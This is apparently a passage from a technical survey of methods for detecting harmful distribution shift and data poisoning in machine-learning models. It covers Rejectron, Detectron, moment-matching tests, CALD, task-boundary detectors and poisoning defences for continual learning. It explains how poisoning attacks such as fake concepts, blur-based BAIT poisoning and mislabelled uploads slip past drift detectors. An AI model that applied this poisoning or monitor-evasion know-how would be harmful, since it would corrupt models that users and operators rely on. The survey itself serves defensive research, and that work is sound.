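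In one experiment, the test checked whether a digit classifier's error had risen by 10% on images that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently harmed a classifier of small photographs. A test for any change in the data could justifiably have flagged all of these.

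This method needs labels, so in breast screening, where the correct answer can take years to emerge, the alarm would come far too late.

### Abstaining where the training data leave doubt

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier's accuracy can be guaranteed without labels for the new inputs, if the classifier may abstain and can see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to do so. Accuracy is otherwise hard to guarantee because nobody can predict the labels of inputs that look nothing like the training data, and an attacker who finds one familiar-looking input that the classifier gets wrong can send thousands of copies of it.

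They call this PQ learning. The learning algorithm receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$, which can be any distribution at all. It returns a classifier $h$ and a region $S$ of inputs that it accepts, and abstains everywhere else. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, two quantities measure its performance:

$$\mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S],\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S\ \text{and}\ h(x)\neq f(x)]$$

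Let $\mathrm{rej}_P$ be the share of ordinary inputs, drawn from $P$, that the algorithm rejects, and let $\mathrm{err}_Q$ be the share of new inputs, drawn from $Q$, that it accepts and gets wrong. An algorithm PQ-learns a class of rules $C$ if, given enough data, it makes $\mathrm{rej}_P+\mathrm{err}_Q$ at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every true rule $f$ in $C$.

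The definition limits rejections on $P$ because no algorithm could limit them on $Q$. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, rejecting them all may be the only safe choice. The share of new inputs the algorithm rejects is at most $\mathrm{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$.

The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, looks for doubt by training rivals to the deployed classifier:

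1. Train $h$ on the labelled data, so that it makes no mistakes there.
2. Search $C$ for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let $h$ classify whatever remains.

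For example, let each input be a single number, and let $C$ contain all rules of the form "positive if the number is at least $t$". The training inputs 1, 2 and 3 are negative and 7, 8 and 9 are positive, so the true threshold could be anywhere above 3 and up to 7. Suppose $h$ uses a threshold of 5, $\varepsilon=0.2$, and the ten test inputs are 2, 2.5, 3, 6, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 8, 9 and 12.

A rival with a threshold of 7 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with $h$ on the four inputs between 6 and 6.3. Those four are 40% of the test set, so Rejectron rejects every input from 5 up to 7. The remaining rivals have thresholds between 3 and 5, where there are no test inputs, so the algorithm stops.

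The cluster around 6 could come from an attacker who knows the true threshold is 6.5 and is exploiting the model's mistake. It could equally come from a new group of patients whom the model classifies correctly. Rejectron abstains in both cases because the training data do not determine the correct label there. If only one test input had fallen there, Rejectron would have accepted it, since one possible mistake in ten is within the allowed 20%.

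Rejectron accepts few test inputs that $h$ gets wrong. The true rule $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the training data, so it is a possible rival. If Rejectron had accepted $h$'s errors on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all of those, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron also rejects few ordinary inputs. It never rejects a training input, and it stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds because each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test set. A rejection region that is built in so few steps and contains no training inputs is unlikely to contain many other inputs from $P$.

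The guarantee survives an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and Rejectron's code, and who replaces any number of test inputs with anything they like. With $n$ training and $n$ test inputs, the error rate on the test set and the rejection rate on the original, unaltered inputs are both at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$, the largest number of inputs that rules in $C$ can label in every possible way. For thresholds $d$ is 1, so with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, both rates are at most 5.4%. With $d=1{,}000$ and the same amount of data, the formula gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. Large neural networks are far richer than that.

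Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas learning without a shift achieves roughly $d/n$. With a shift, halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much.

They also tested a simplified version, which trains a model to distinguish training images from test images and abstains where that model succeeds. The task was to classify eight handwritten lower-case letters. For the adversarial test, they found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 almost identical copies of each to an equal number of ordinary images. For the natural test, they added capital letters instead. With a suitable threshold, the simplified version had low error on both test sets and rejected few ordinary letters. Most of what it rejected was the attacker's copies in the adversarial test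 and capitals in the natural one, so it handled the attack and the benign shift in the same way. SelectiveNet, an earlier classifier that can abstain but judges each image separately, rejected 24% of the adversarial test set, little more than the 21% of ordinary letters it rejected, and failed on the attacker's images.

### Turning disagreement into an alarm

Rejectron is impractical for a deployed neural network. It handles only two classes, and it gives training inputs more weight than test inputs by repeating each training input $n+1$ times, which turns 10,000 examples into about 100 million. It also assumes that training always finds the best classifier in $C$. A flexible network can usually learn to disagree with the deployed model on almost any small batch, whether or not the data has shifted.

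Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, get around this by measuring how much easier disagreement is on the new inputs than on ordinary ones. Their test, Detectron, starts from the deployed model and trains a rival on two goals: give the correct labels on the training data, and contradict the deployed model on the query batch. For a query that the deployed model $f$ puts in class $f(x)$, the second goal uses the loss

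$$\tilde\ell=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $g_c(x)$ is the probability that the rival gives class $c$. With three classes, a rival that gives $f$'s choice a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. One that gives $f$'s choice almost nothing and each of the others about 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, the minimum.

The second goal has a weight of $1/(m+1)$ for a batch of $m$ queries. In a batch of 50, contradicting $f$ on every query therefore counts 50/51 as much as getting one training label right, so training does not favor getting training labels wrong in order to contradict $f$. This weighting replaces Rejectron's millions of copies. Detectron trains up to five rivals in turn, each on the queries where no earlier rival contradicted $f$, and records the share of the batch on which at least one rival contradicts $f$.

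To set a baseline, the test repeats the whole procedure on 100 batches of held-out reference inputs. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the query batch is higher than on 95% of the reference batches. A second version measures the entropy of the averaged predictions, which is high when the deployed model and its rivals spread their predictions over many classes.

The table shows the share of shifted batches that the entropy version detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The figure in brackets is for the best of seven competing methods, and the best method differed from column to column.

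| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients from another country's clinics | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

These detection rates are high for such small batches. On the tissue data, ten images were enough to detect nearly every shift, while a KS test on the classifier's outputs detected 16% of shifts. The method probably does better because it uses the training labels, which indicate the distinctions that matter for the task.

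But all three shifts lowered the model's accuracy, and the false-alarm rate of 5% applies to batches that had not shifted. The experiments therefore show that Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones. Some indirect evidence links the rivals' disagreement to harm. The deployed model was more accurate on the CIFAR images that no rival contradicted, and its accuracy on them rose as Ginsberg and colleagues added rivals. The contradicted images were therefore often its mistakes.

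The first row of the table also shows that whether an alarm is correct depends on the question being asked. An alarm over CIFAR-10.1 counts as a success here because the shift lowers accuracy, but *USAD* counted it as an error because no attacker was involved.

Each test requires some training, though usually not much. With 100 CIFAR images, ten training steps were enough to separate shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. Training for too long made the test worse, because the rivals eventually learned to disagree with the deployed model on everything. Another version of the test trains the rivals on half the batch and measures disagreement on the other half, and it comes with a proof that excess disagreement implies a shift. The team did not use it because half of a ten-input batch is too little data.

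### Accepting a whole batch with a guarantee

If Detectron stays silent, the model may be fine or the test may have missed the problem. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a kind of test whose acceptance carries a guarantee. The algorithm sees labelled training data and an unlabelled batch, and either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier. It has to satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

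- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Always accepting would violate the first condition, and always rejecting would violate the second. If a shift is harmless, the algorithm may accept or reject.

The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of features:

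1. Compute the average of every product of up to $k$ features in the new batch, such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$.
2. Reject the batch if any of these averages is too far from its value under the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled training data, and use its sign as the prediction.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution must also nearly agree on the new one. The true rule must lie between two polynomials that are close to each other on average, but it doesn't have to be a polynomial itself.

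The number of moments grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million with 100 features and $k=4$. For halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, Klivans and colleagues avoid high-degree moments when the labels have no noise, and get a running time of $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$, where $d$ is now the number of features. With noisy labels, the running time is roughly $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Both results assume that the training inputs follow a simple known distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other classes, including convex sets, they prove that every algorithm of this kind needs time exponential in $d$. Real images have thousands of pixels and do not follow a Gaussian, so these results are far from providing a usable test for a deployed image classifier.

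Moment matching is also too strict. If one input in 10,000 has a feature with the value 100, the average square of that feature roughly doubles from its usual value of 1, and the algorithm may reject the entire batch. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, by Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), instead requires only that no low-degree polynomial has a much larger average square on the batch than on the training distribution. When a polynomial violates this requirement, its algorithm finds a region where the polynomial's square is so large that nearly all the inputs there must be outliers, and removes them. It repeats this until no violation remains.

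The resulting test accepts batches whose total variation distance from the training distribution is of order $\varepsilon$. The same technique gives a PQ learner that abstains only on the outliers. For noise-free halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, this learner runs in time $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$, whereas Goel and colleagues report that all earlier PQ learners took time exponential in some power of $d$.

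Tolerance here refers to the share of inputs that differ, not how far each one has moved. An attack that changes every image by a few brightness steps can therefore be a very large shift in this sense.

### When the correct answers change

All of these label-free guarantees assume that the correct answer for each input has not changed. In the threshold example, suppose a new guideline raises the true threshold to 10. The model would then get the inputs 8 and 9 wrong, but Rejectron would accept both, because every rival that fits the old labels also classifies them as positive. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a detector of illegal images, which meets the assumption until the law changes.

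Subtle adversarial examples satisfy the assumption, because they change the input but not its correct label. Rejectron's guarantee holds even if an attacker adds correctly labeled inputs to the training data, but it fails if the attacker can add false labels.

The true rule also has to belong to the class $C$. Rejectron accepted the test input 12, which is far from all the training data, only because every threshold rule that fits the data classifies it as positive. If the true rule were "positive between 5 and 10", the model would misclassify 12 and Rejectron would still accept it.

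In practice, no rule in the class is likely to be perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if some rule in $C$ has an error of at most $\eta$ on both the old and the new data, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate on new data and its rejection rate on old data both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=2\%$, that limit is 5%. Similarly, the error bound guaranteed by the test of Klivans and colleagues has to grow in proportion to $\lambda$, the smallest combined error that any single rule in the class makes on the old and new data. A change in the correct answers raises $\lambda$, and an operator without new labels cannot measure $\lambda$.

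### Shifts that are large but harmless

A better test of whether disagreement measures harm has to include shifts that do no damage. Nguyen and colleagues include several in their evaluation of CALD, a monitor for tabular foundation models. These models use a labelled table as an example and predict the labels of new rows without retraining.

Much as Detectron does, CALD briefly trains the model's final layers to give the correct labels on a small trusted set, called the anchor, and to contradict the model's earlier predictions on the query batch. It then measures the loss on the anchor. If the queries resemble the anchor rows, the two goals conflict, because contradicting the predictions on the queries also damages those on the anchor. If the queries are in a different region of feature space, the model can satisfy both goals, and the anchor loss falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when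 the anchor loss is unusually low, using a threshold set by repeated trials with ordinary batches.

The team tested CALD on 14 shifts with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, using batches of 128 rows. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On six of the seven harmful shifts, at least one version of CALD detected 99% or more of the batches. On the seventh, involving heart patients, both versions detected 71%.

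The table gives the results for the other seven shifts, where a good harm detector should not raise an alarm. The last three columns give the share of batches with no alarm.

| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: men to women | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hospital readmission: emergency to elective patients | +2.3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
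| Product reviews: new reviewers | −1.5 | 92% | 87% | 66% |
| Credit default: university to graduate-school clients | −2.8 | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Income: one US state to another | −3.1 | 98% | 42% | 0% |
| Bank marketing: before to after the 2008 crash | −4.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces: new pairings of hair colour and sex | −4.5 | 27% | 97% | 54% |

CALD clearly does better than MMD, which raised an alarm over nearly everything in five of the seven cases. But CALD is unreliable. It almost always raised a false alarm over the elective patients, even though the model was more accurate on them than on the emergency patients. On three of the shifts, its verdict depended heavily on which of the two models the operator used. Its failure on the bank shift is less clear, since a loss of 4.4 points only just counts as harmless.

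Nguyen and colleagues examined four of these shifts more closely: readmission, credit default, bank marketing and income by state. MMD and two measures of distance in feature space separated old from new data with AUROCs of at least 0.92 on all four. In the paper's table, two detectors based on the model's outputs fell to 0.72 and 0.76 on one shift each, although the text gives 0.9 or above for every standalone detector tried. CALD, used with whichever model separated the data better, had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00. Because the data had changed, the detectors of change were right to respond, and CALD responded too.

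The paper explains this with an exact formula for the loss of accuracy. If $r(x,y)$ is the ratio of the new probability of an example to its old probability, then

$$\text{accuracy on }P-\text{accuracy on }Q=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(r(x,y)-1)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{the model is wrong on }(x,y)\}\big]$$

Only examples that the model gets wrong contribute to the loss. Suppose the reference data contain three groups: A (50%) and B (40%), which the model always gets right, and C (10%), which it always gets wrong. If A shrinks to 10% and B grows to 80%, accuracy stays at 90%. If A instead shrinks to 10% and C grows to 50%, accuracy falls to 50%. The total variation distance from the reference data is 0.4 in both cases. A detector that measures how much the features have changed, but not where the model is wrong, cannot reliably distinguish the two shifts.

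Nguyen and colleagues propose a second check that compares the model's average confidence on the new batch with its confidence in the correct labels of the anchor. An alarm would then require both a low anchor loss and a fall in confidence. Because this adds a condition, it can only reduce false alarms. It also relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but PGD attacks often cause confident mistakes. They list adversarial inputs as outside CALD's scope, along with new classes and changes in the correct answers.

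### What a test for harm misses

An attack on one chosen victim barely changes average accuracy, so it fits within the errors that all these methods allow. In the earlier threshold calculation, Rejectron's guarantee allowed errors on up to 5.4% of 10,000 test inputs, or about 540 mistakes. Those mistakes can fall on anyone's inputs, including the single input an attacker needs the model to get wrong. Tracking the error rate with a tolerance of five percentage points has the same weakness, even with a correct label for every input.

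A legitimate new task can set off a correct alarm about harm. If a customer starts sending photographs of products that the model has never seen, its predictions will be wrong. The operator should stop trusting those predictions but not block the customer, since the model may only need to learn the new products. An attacker's images can cause just as many errors, and training on them could do lasting damage.

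## Deciding whether the model may learn from the changed data

The harm from an attacker's inputs ends when the inputs stop, unless the operator has trained the model on them. In that case, the harm stays in the weights and can affect users who never sent anything unusual. But if the operator never trains the model on changed data, it won't learn to handle a new product line or a new group of patients.

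Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining when the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. If only the inputs have changed, Oda recommends reweighting the data or collecting more, because retraining would waste labels and could make the model's confidence less reliable. Common detectors can't distinguish these cases. Those that track errors treat every alarm as a change in the correct answers, while those that compare inputs can detect only a change in the inputs. Oda's monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial streams, but those streams simulated benign drift.

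### Inferring a new task

Early continual learning methods relied on announced boundaries between tasks, because the end of a task is a good time to protect what the model has learned. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018) removed this requirement and tested its method on recognising faces in television series and on avoiding collisions.

A detector can infer a boundary between tasks from a sudden drop in how well the model fits the incoming data. The detector in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay* (2021) reports a new task when the log-likelihood of incoming batches stays below 80% of its recent average for more than ten checks. It then cannot report another for at least 500 training steps. When ten classes arrived one after another, it found each boundary after about ten steps.

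*Towards Continual, Online, Self-Supervised Depth* (2021) uses a gradual version of this signal. A scene at night may count as a different task from the same scene by day. The method compares the current loss with the mean and standard deviation of recent losses. If these are 0.20 and 0.02, a loss of 0.26 is three standard deviations above the mean, so the method assigns a high probability to a new task. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) instead tracks the model's uncertainty, which requires no labels. In its experiments on scrambled MNIST digits, uncertainty appeared less sensitive than the loss to the choice of threshold.

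Erden, Gasmi and Faltings (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition*, use reconstruction error. Their agent learns to act in several environments, and keeps a separate network for each:

1. Train a network to act in the first environment, and collect the images it receives.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress those images and reconstruct them.
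3. Measure the average reconstruction error on batches of held-out images, fit a bell curve to these averages, and use its 99th percentile as the threshold.
4. At the start of each later episode, pass the new images through every stored autoencoder. If all the errors exceed their thresholds, create a new network and a new autoencoder. Otherwise, use the network whose autoencoder has the smallest error.

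For example, if the batch errors average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the threshold is about 0.0247. Erden and colleagues tested the agent on three small grid worlds and three Atari games. Their agent kept its earlier skills, while an ordinary agent lost them completely. In the grid worlds they used the 90th percentile, so roughly one batch in ten from a familiar environment would exceed that environment's threshold.

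Other systems cluster embeddings. *MedCRP-CL* (2026) groups medical imaging tasks by the embeddings of their text prompts, using a Chinese restaurant process, which gives each existing cluster a prior weight equal to its size and a new cluster a weight of $\alpha$. After 15 tasks with $\alpha=5$, a new cluster has a prior probability of 5/20, or 25%, before accounting for how well the next task fits each cluster. The number of clusters depends on both $\alpha$ and how tightly the encoder packs the embeddings. The paper's default encoder, CLIP, produced five groups over a wider range of $\alpha$ than the nine alternatives did.

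Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, measure how a batch would change the model. Their method, FiUni, fine-tunes a language model on a stream of batches. For a given layer, it records the inputs to the layer and the gradients at its output, which show how training would push that output. It then finds the $r$ main directions of the inputs, $V$, and of the gradients, $U$. The similarity between batches $i$ and $j$ is

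$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{2r}\Big(\|U_i^\top U_j\|_F^2+\|V_i^\top V_j\|_F^2\Big)$$

which is 1 when the main directions span the same space and 0 when they are all at right angles. If $r=2$ and the batches share one direction of each kind but no others, the similarity is 0.5.

FiUni compares each batch with the tasks it has stored. If the highest similarity is above an upper threshold, it continues training the matching task's parameters. If the highest similarity is below a lower threshold, it creates new parameters. Between the two thresholds, it expands the closest existing set. To avoid reacting to noise, it reuses or creates a task only when two consecutive batches lead to the same decision. Han and colleagues point out that the resulting tasks may not match those a person would define.

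### A fake task sets off the same signals

Suppose an attacker uploads thousands of photographs of a poisonous plant labelled "edible". If the plant is new to the system, the photographs may lower the likelihood, exceed every autoencoder's threshold and form their own cluster. Training on them may also produce gradients in new directions. An honest botanist who uploaded the same photographs with correct labels could set off the same signals, although the gradients might differ.

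Waiting for ten checks or two matching batches filters out chance fluctuations, but it doesn't stop an attacker with enough photographs to keep going. Mixed traffic causes the opposite problem. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting and Remembering in Continual Learning with Optimal Relevance Mapping* (2021) points out that task detectors often apply Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, to batches that each come from a single task. These detectors fail when a batch mixes old and new data, as it would if several customers shared a service.

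*Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks* (Shang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a method for separating new classes from changes in known ones. When the distribution changes, the method removes a set percentage of the most distant samples and tests the rest again. It reports a new class if the difference disappears and drift if the difference remains. The operator can use this result to decide whether to investigate a new class or collect fresh labels for the old ones. However, the mislabelled plant would also look like a new class, because its photographs would be among the distant samples.

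The damage from a wrong verdict depends on where the system stores what it learns. Erden and colleagues' system gives a fake task its own network and leaves the others intact, so the task affects only later inputs matched to it. FiUni adds the updates from all tasks to the same weights, so a fake task's update can alter the results for inputs that partly overlap with its main directions, though not for inputs at right angles to them. The method in *Unsupervised Video Continual Learning via Non-Parametric Deep Embedded Clustering* (2025) stores examples from each cluster and reuses them whenever it learns a new task, including any fake ones.

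Classifying poisoned data as a familiar task may do more damage than classifying it as a new one. FiUni would train the familiar task's existing parameters on the attacker's data, instead of isolating the damage in new parameters.

### Scattered poison and whole fake concepts

In research on data streams, a concept is a pattern of inputs and labels that holds for some time. An attacker can poison a stream with scattered instances or with enough similar ones to form a fake concept. Either kind of poisoning can make the model adapt wrongly or prevent it from adapting, according to a taxonomy introduced with RRBM-DD, a drift detector designed to withstand both.

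| | Wrong adaptation | Blocked adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered instances | The model fits the attacker's noise too closely | Examples of the old concept slow the response to a real change |
| Whole fake concept | The model adapts to a change that never happened | Reinforcing the old concept hides a real change |

According to the taxonomy, scattered instances do not cause false drift alarms, but they distort what the model learns when it adapts. A fake concept is more dangerous because its instances are consistent with one another, so an outlier filter would probably accept them and a drift detector may treat them as the start of a new period.

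RRBM-DD uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns to reconstruct each input and its class label from a compressed representation. It tracks the average reconstruction error of each batch and reports drift when the earlier trend in that error no longer helps to predict the next trend. To limit an attacker's influence on the detector itself, RRBM-DD also reduces the effect of extreme instances on training and switches off input units that appear corrupted.

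Its designers tested it on 12 streams, six artificial and six real. In one experiment, they gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the instances. In another, they inserted between 10 and 100 fake concepts of 250 instances each. They measured the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 72% is a loss of 0.2. In the first experiment, RRBM-DD had a smaller loss than five standard detectors on all 12 streams. In the second, the classifiers that relied on the standard detectors eventually did worse than random guessing, while RRBM-DD remained useful. The feature that limits extreme instances helped more against random wrong labels, and the one that switches off units helped more against fake concepts.

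RRBM-DD needs class labels, but it still worked when only 5% to 30% of the instances had them. A label-free detector could not have replaced it in the first experiment, because flipping a label doesn't change the input.

The designers also assume that attacks usually make up a small share of the stream, while a real change becomes more common over time. Share is a weak basis for telling them apart, because an attacker with many accounts can send more data than a small group of new customers, and a filter that discounts rare patterns may discard the customers' data. The share also depends on the period measured, so an attack that makes up 5% of a year's data could make up half of one week's.

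Standard drift alarms are a poor guide to whether changed data has been poisoned. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices and monitored it with EDDM, which raises an alarm when a model's errors become more closely spaced. In one run with noise added to 40% of the training samples, EDDM raised 24 alarms, only one of which coincided with a poisoned sample. When the team flipped labels, no alarms coincided with poisoned samples.

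These overlap counts are hard to interpret. With 40% of the samples poisoned, about ten of 24 alarms should have hit poisoned samples even if the alarms came at random times. When the team flipped every label, every alarm should have hit a poisoned sample, so the comparison may not have matched the alarms to the right samples. The total number of alarms is clearer evidence. Three of the five classifiers had 13 alarms with no poisoning, and two of those also had 13 when the team flipped 40% of the labels.

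Drift detectors can also respond to poisoned data differently from the classifiers they protect. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found this for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

### Poison confined to one task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for a single task, cannot see the model or any other task's data, and does not change any labels. The paper simulates the attack with ordinary image corruptions such as blur. Its BAIT version corrupts every image in half of the task's classes, which encourages the model to separate the classes by blur instead of content.

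The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when BAIT affected the third of five tasks. Joint training uses all ten classes at once. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the model on the tasks in sequence. It stores no old images and is designed to keep the model's outputs close to those of its previous version.

| Training | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
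| Joint, clean | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Joint, poisoned | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| LwF, clean | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| LwF, poisoned | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

In joint training, the damage was limited to the poisoned classes. Under LwF, it spread to earlier and later tasks because the model learned from the poisoned images without any clean ones from other classes to correct it. On CIFAR-100, the same attack reduced LwF's overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9%. Accuracy under elastic weight consolidation fell much less, from 33.9% to 31.8%, but that method had performed poorly even on clean data.

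When the team made the model harder to change by strengthening LwF's penalty for departing from the old outputs, the attack did less damage to later tasks but more to earlier ones.

These results also contradict the assumption that attacks are rare. On CIFAR-100, the poisoned images made up 5% of the whole stream but half of the task's images. The attacker needed this concentration, since corrupting only 80% of the images in the chosen classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. A filter designed to catch a few outliers in each batch would be poorly suited to such an attack.

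Monitoring accuracy during the task doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who holds back some of the new data for validation will hold back poisoned images too. In the experiments, accuracy on these images looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean images from the same classes was much lower.

Pawlak and colleagues therefore look at how the task changes the model. A task vector usually means the difference between a model's weights before and after it learns a task. Their detector measures the effect of that difference on the network's activations, the values that each layer passes to the next:

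1. Save the model, train it on the new task, and run the task's data through both versions.
2. Average each layer's activations and measure how far the average has moved.
3. Add up these distances from the first layer to the last.
4. Plot the running total and measure the angle of the line from its first point to its last.
5. Report poisoning if the angle is larger than a threshold from an early task that the operator knows to be clean.

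If the running total rises from 1 to 9 over four layers, the line has a slope of 2 and an angle of 63 degrees. A rise from 1 to 13 gives 72 degrees. The threshold was the largest angle found across several training runs on the clean task with different random seeds.

The detector caught 80% of attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of BAIT attacks. The paper describes its test set as 8% poisoned, but the percentages in its tables fit 45 clean tasks, one of them wrongly flagged, and 20 poisoned ones. At these rates, in 1,000 tasks containing ten BAIT attacks, the detector would catch six of the attacks and wrongly flag about 22 clean tasks. A lower threshold raised BAIT detection to 80%, but the detector then wrongly flagged one clean task in five.

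The experiment doesn't show that the detector recognises attacks in particular. The poison was ordinary blur, which a badly focused camera could also produce, and all the clean tasks were sharp photographs from CIFAR-100. A legitimate task with blurred images could produce the same angle.

### When no guarantee is possible

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when a continual learner can still approach the best possible model. They studied methods that fit each new task while penalising departures from the previous weights. For a model with a single weight, let $m_t$ be the value that fits task $t$ best and $h_t$ the strength of the penalty. With a simple squared loss, the update is

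$$w_t=\frac{m_t+h_t\,w_{t-1}}{1+h_t}$$

If $h_t=t-1$, the weight is the average of all the estimates so far. Suppose honest tasks give estimates that average to the true value of 10. If an attacker shifts every tenth estimate to 15, the weight settles at 10.5, and more data will not correct it. If the attacker shifts only ten estimates in total, the error falls to 0.05 after 1,000 tasks and 0.005 after 10,000.

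Hu and Duan's results cover strategic attackers and more complex models. Hu and Duan call an attack bounded if its size per task grows more slowly than the number of tasks, and shifted if it moves the data in a consistent direction instead of adding noise that averages to zero.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each attack | Shifted | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Bounded | Yes | None |
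| A constant fraction | Unbounded | Yes or no | None |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Possible |
| A constant fraction | Bounded | No | Possible |

The first row is the most relevant to this problem. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect of a poisoned task, but it would also slow learning from honest ones. The learner can't apply it only to poisoned tasks, because shifted poison is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change of task. The impossibility holds even when all honest tasks have the same distribution, which should be the easiest case. Unbounded noise is a different problem because it can overwhelm the useful information in the data.

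The result applies only to methods that use this kind of update, and shows that they cannot guarantee convergence in every case. A system that stored all the estimates in the example could take their median and stay near 10. It would still need a way to handle the case where the new value of 15 was correct.

When attacks are rare, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification. A large change in the weights is ambiguous, because it could come from a poisoned task or from an honest task that is correcting earlier damage. Their score therefore combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of the model's earlier state. With a single weight, it is

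$$d_t=\big|(1+h_t)(w_t-w_{t-1})-h_{t-1}(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\big|$$

Suppose an earlier attack has left the weight at 20 and $h_t$ is always 1. Two honest tasks with estimates of 10 move it to 15 and then to 12.5. These changes are large, but the score is $|2\times(-2.5)-(-5)|=0$ because the two estimates are equal. If the second task is instead poisoned and has an estimate of 30, the weight moves from 15 to 22.5 and the score is 20, the difference between the two estimates.

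The system raises an alarm when the score is far above its recent average. The alarm doesn't identify which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the system discards both updates and restores the earlier weights. Each isolated attack therefore usually causes the system to discard an update from an unpoisoned task too. For linear models, Hu and Duan prove that a version with a formal threshold has an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the total number of tasks.

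They tested the method by dividing CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoning ten at random. It flagged every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a model never attacked. Without the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved more slowly but showed no obvious sign of an attack, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed the poisoning.

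The proof assumes that one set of weights is correct for all honest tasks. If an honest new task required a weight of 30 in the example, it would get the same score of 20 and the system would discard it. The method therefore suits a stream whose honest tasks resemble one another, such as regular deliveries of the same kind of data. It is less suited to deciding whether unfamiliar data comes from a new task or an attack.

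### Models that update on every batch

Test-time adaptation leaves even less time to check the data, because the model learns from each batch while classifying it. A common method adjusts the model to make its predictions on the batch more confident. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the update might change these to 0.7 and 0.3. This helps if the first class is correct but reinforces the mistake if it is not, and the method has no labels to distinguish the two cases.

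Normal-looking predictions are not enough to show that an update was safe. The targeted attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* succeeded at a high rate while several label-free statistics stayed close to normal. These statistics can still reveal cruder attacks that affect many predictions at once.

### Quarantine, trial updates and rollback

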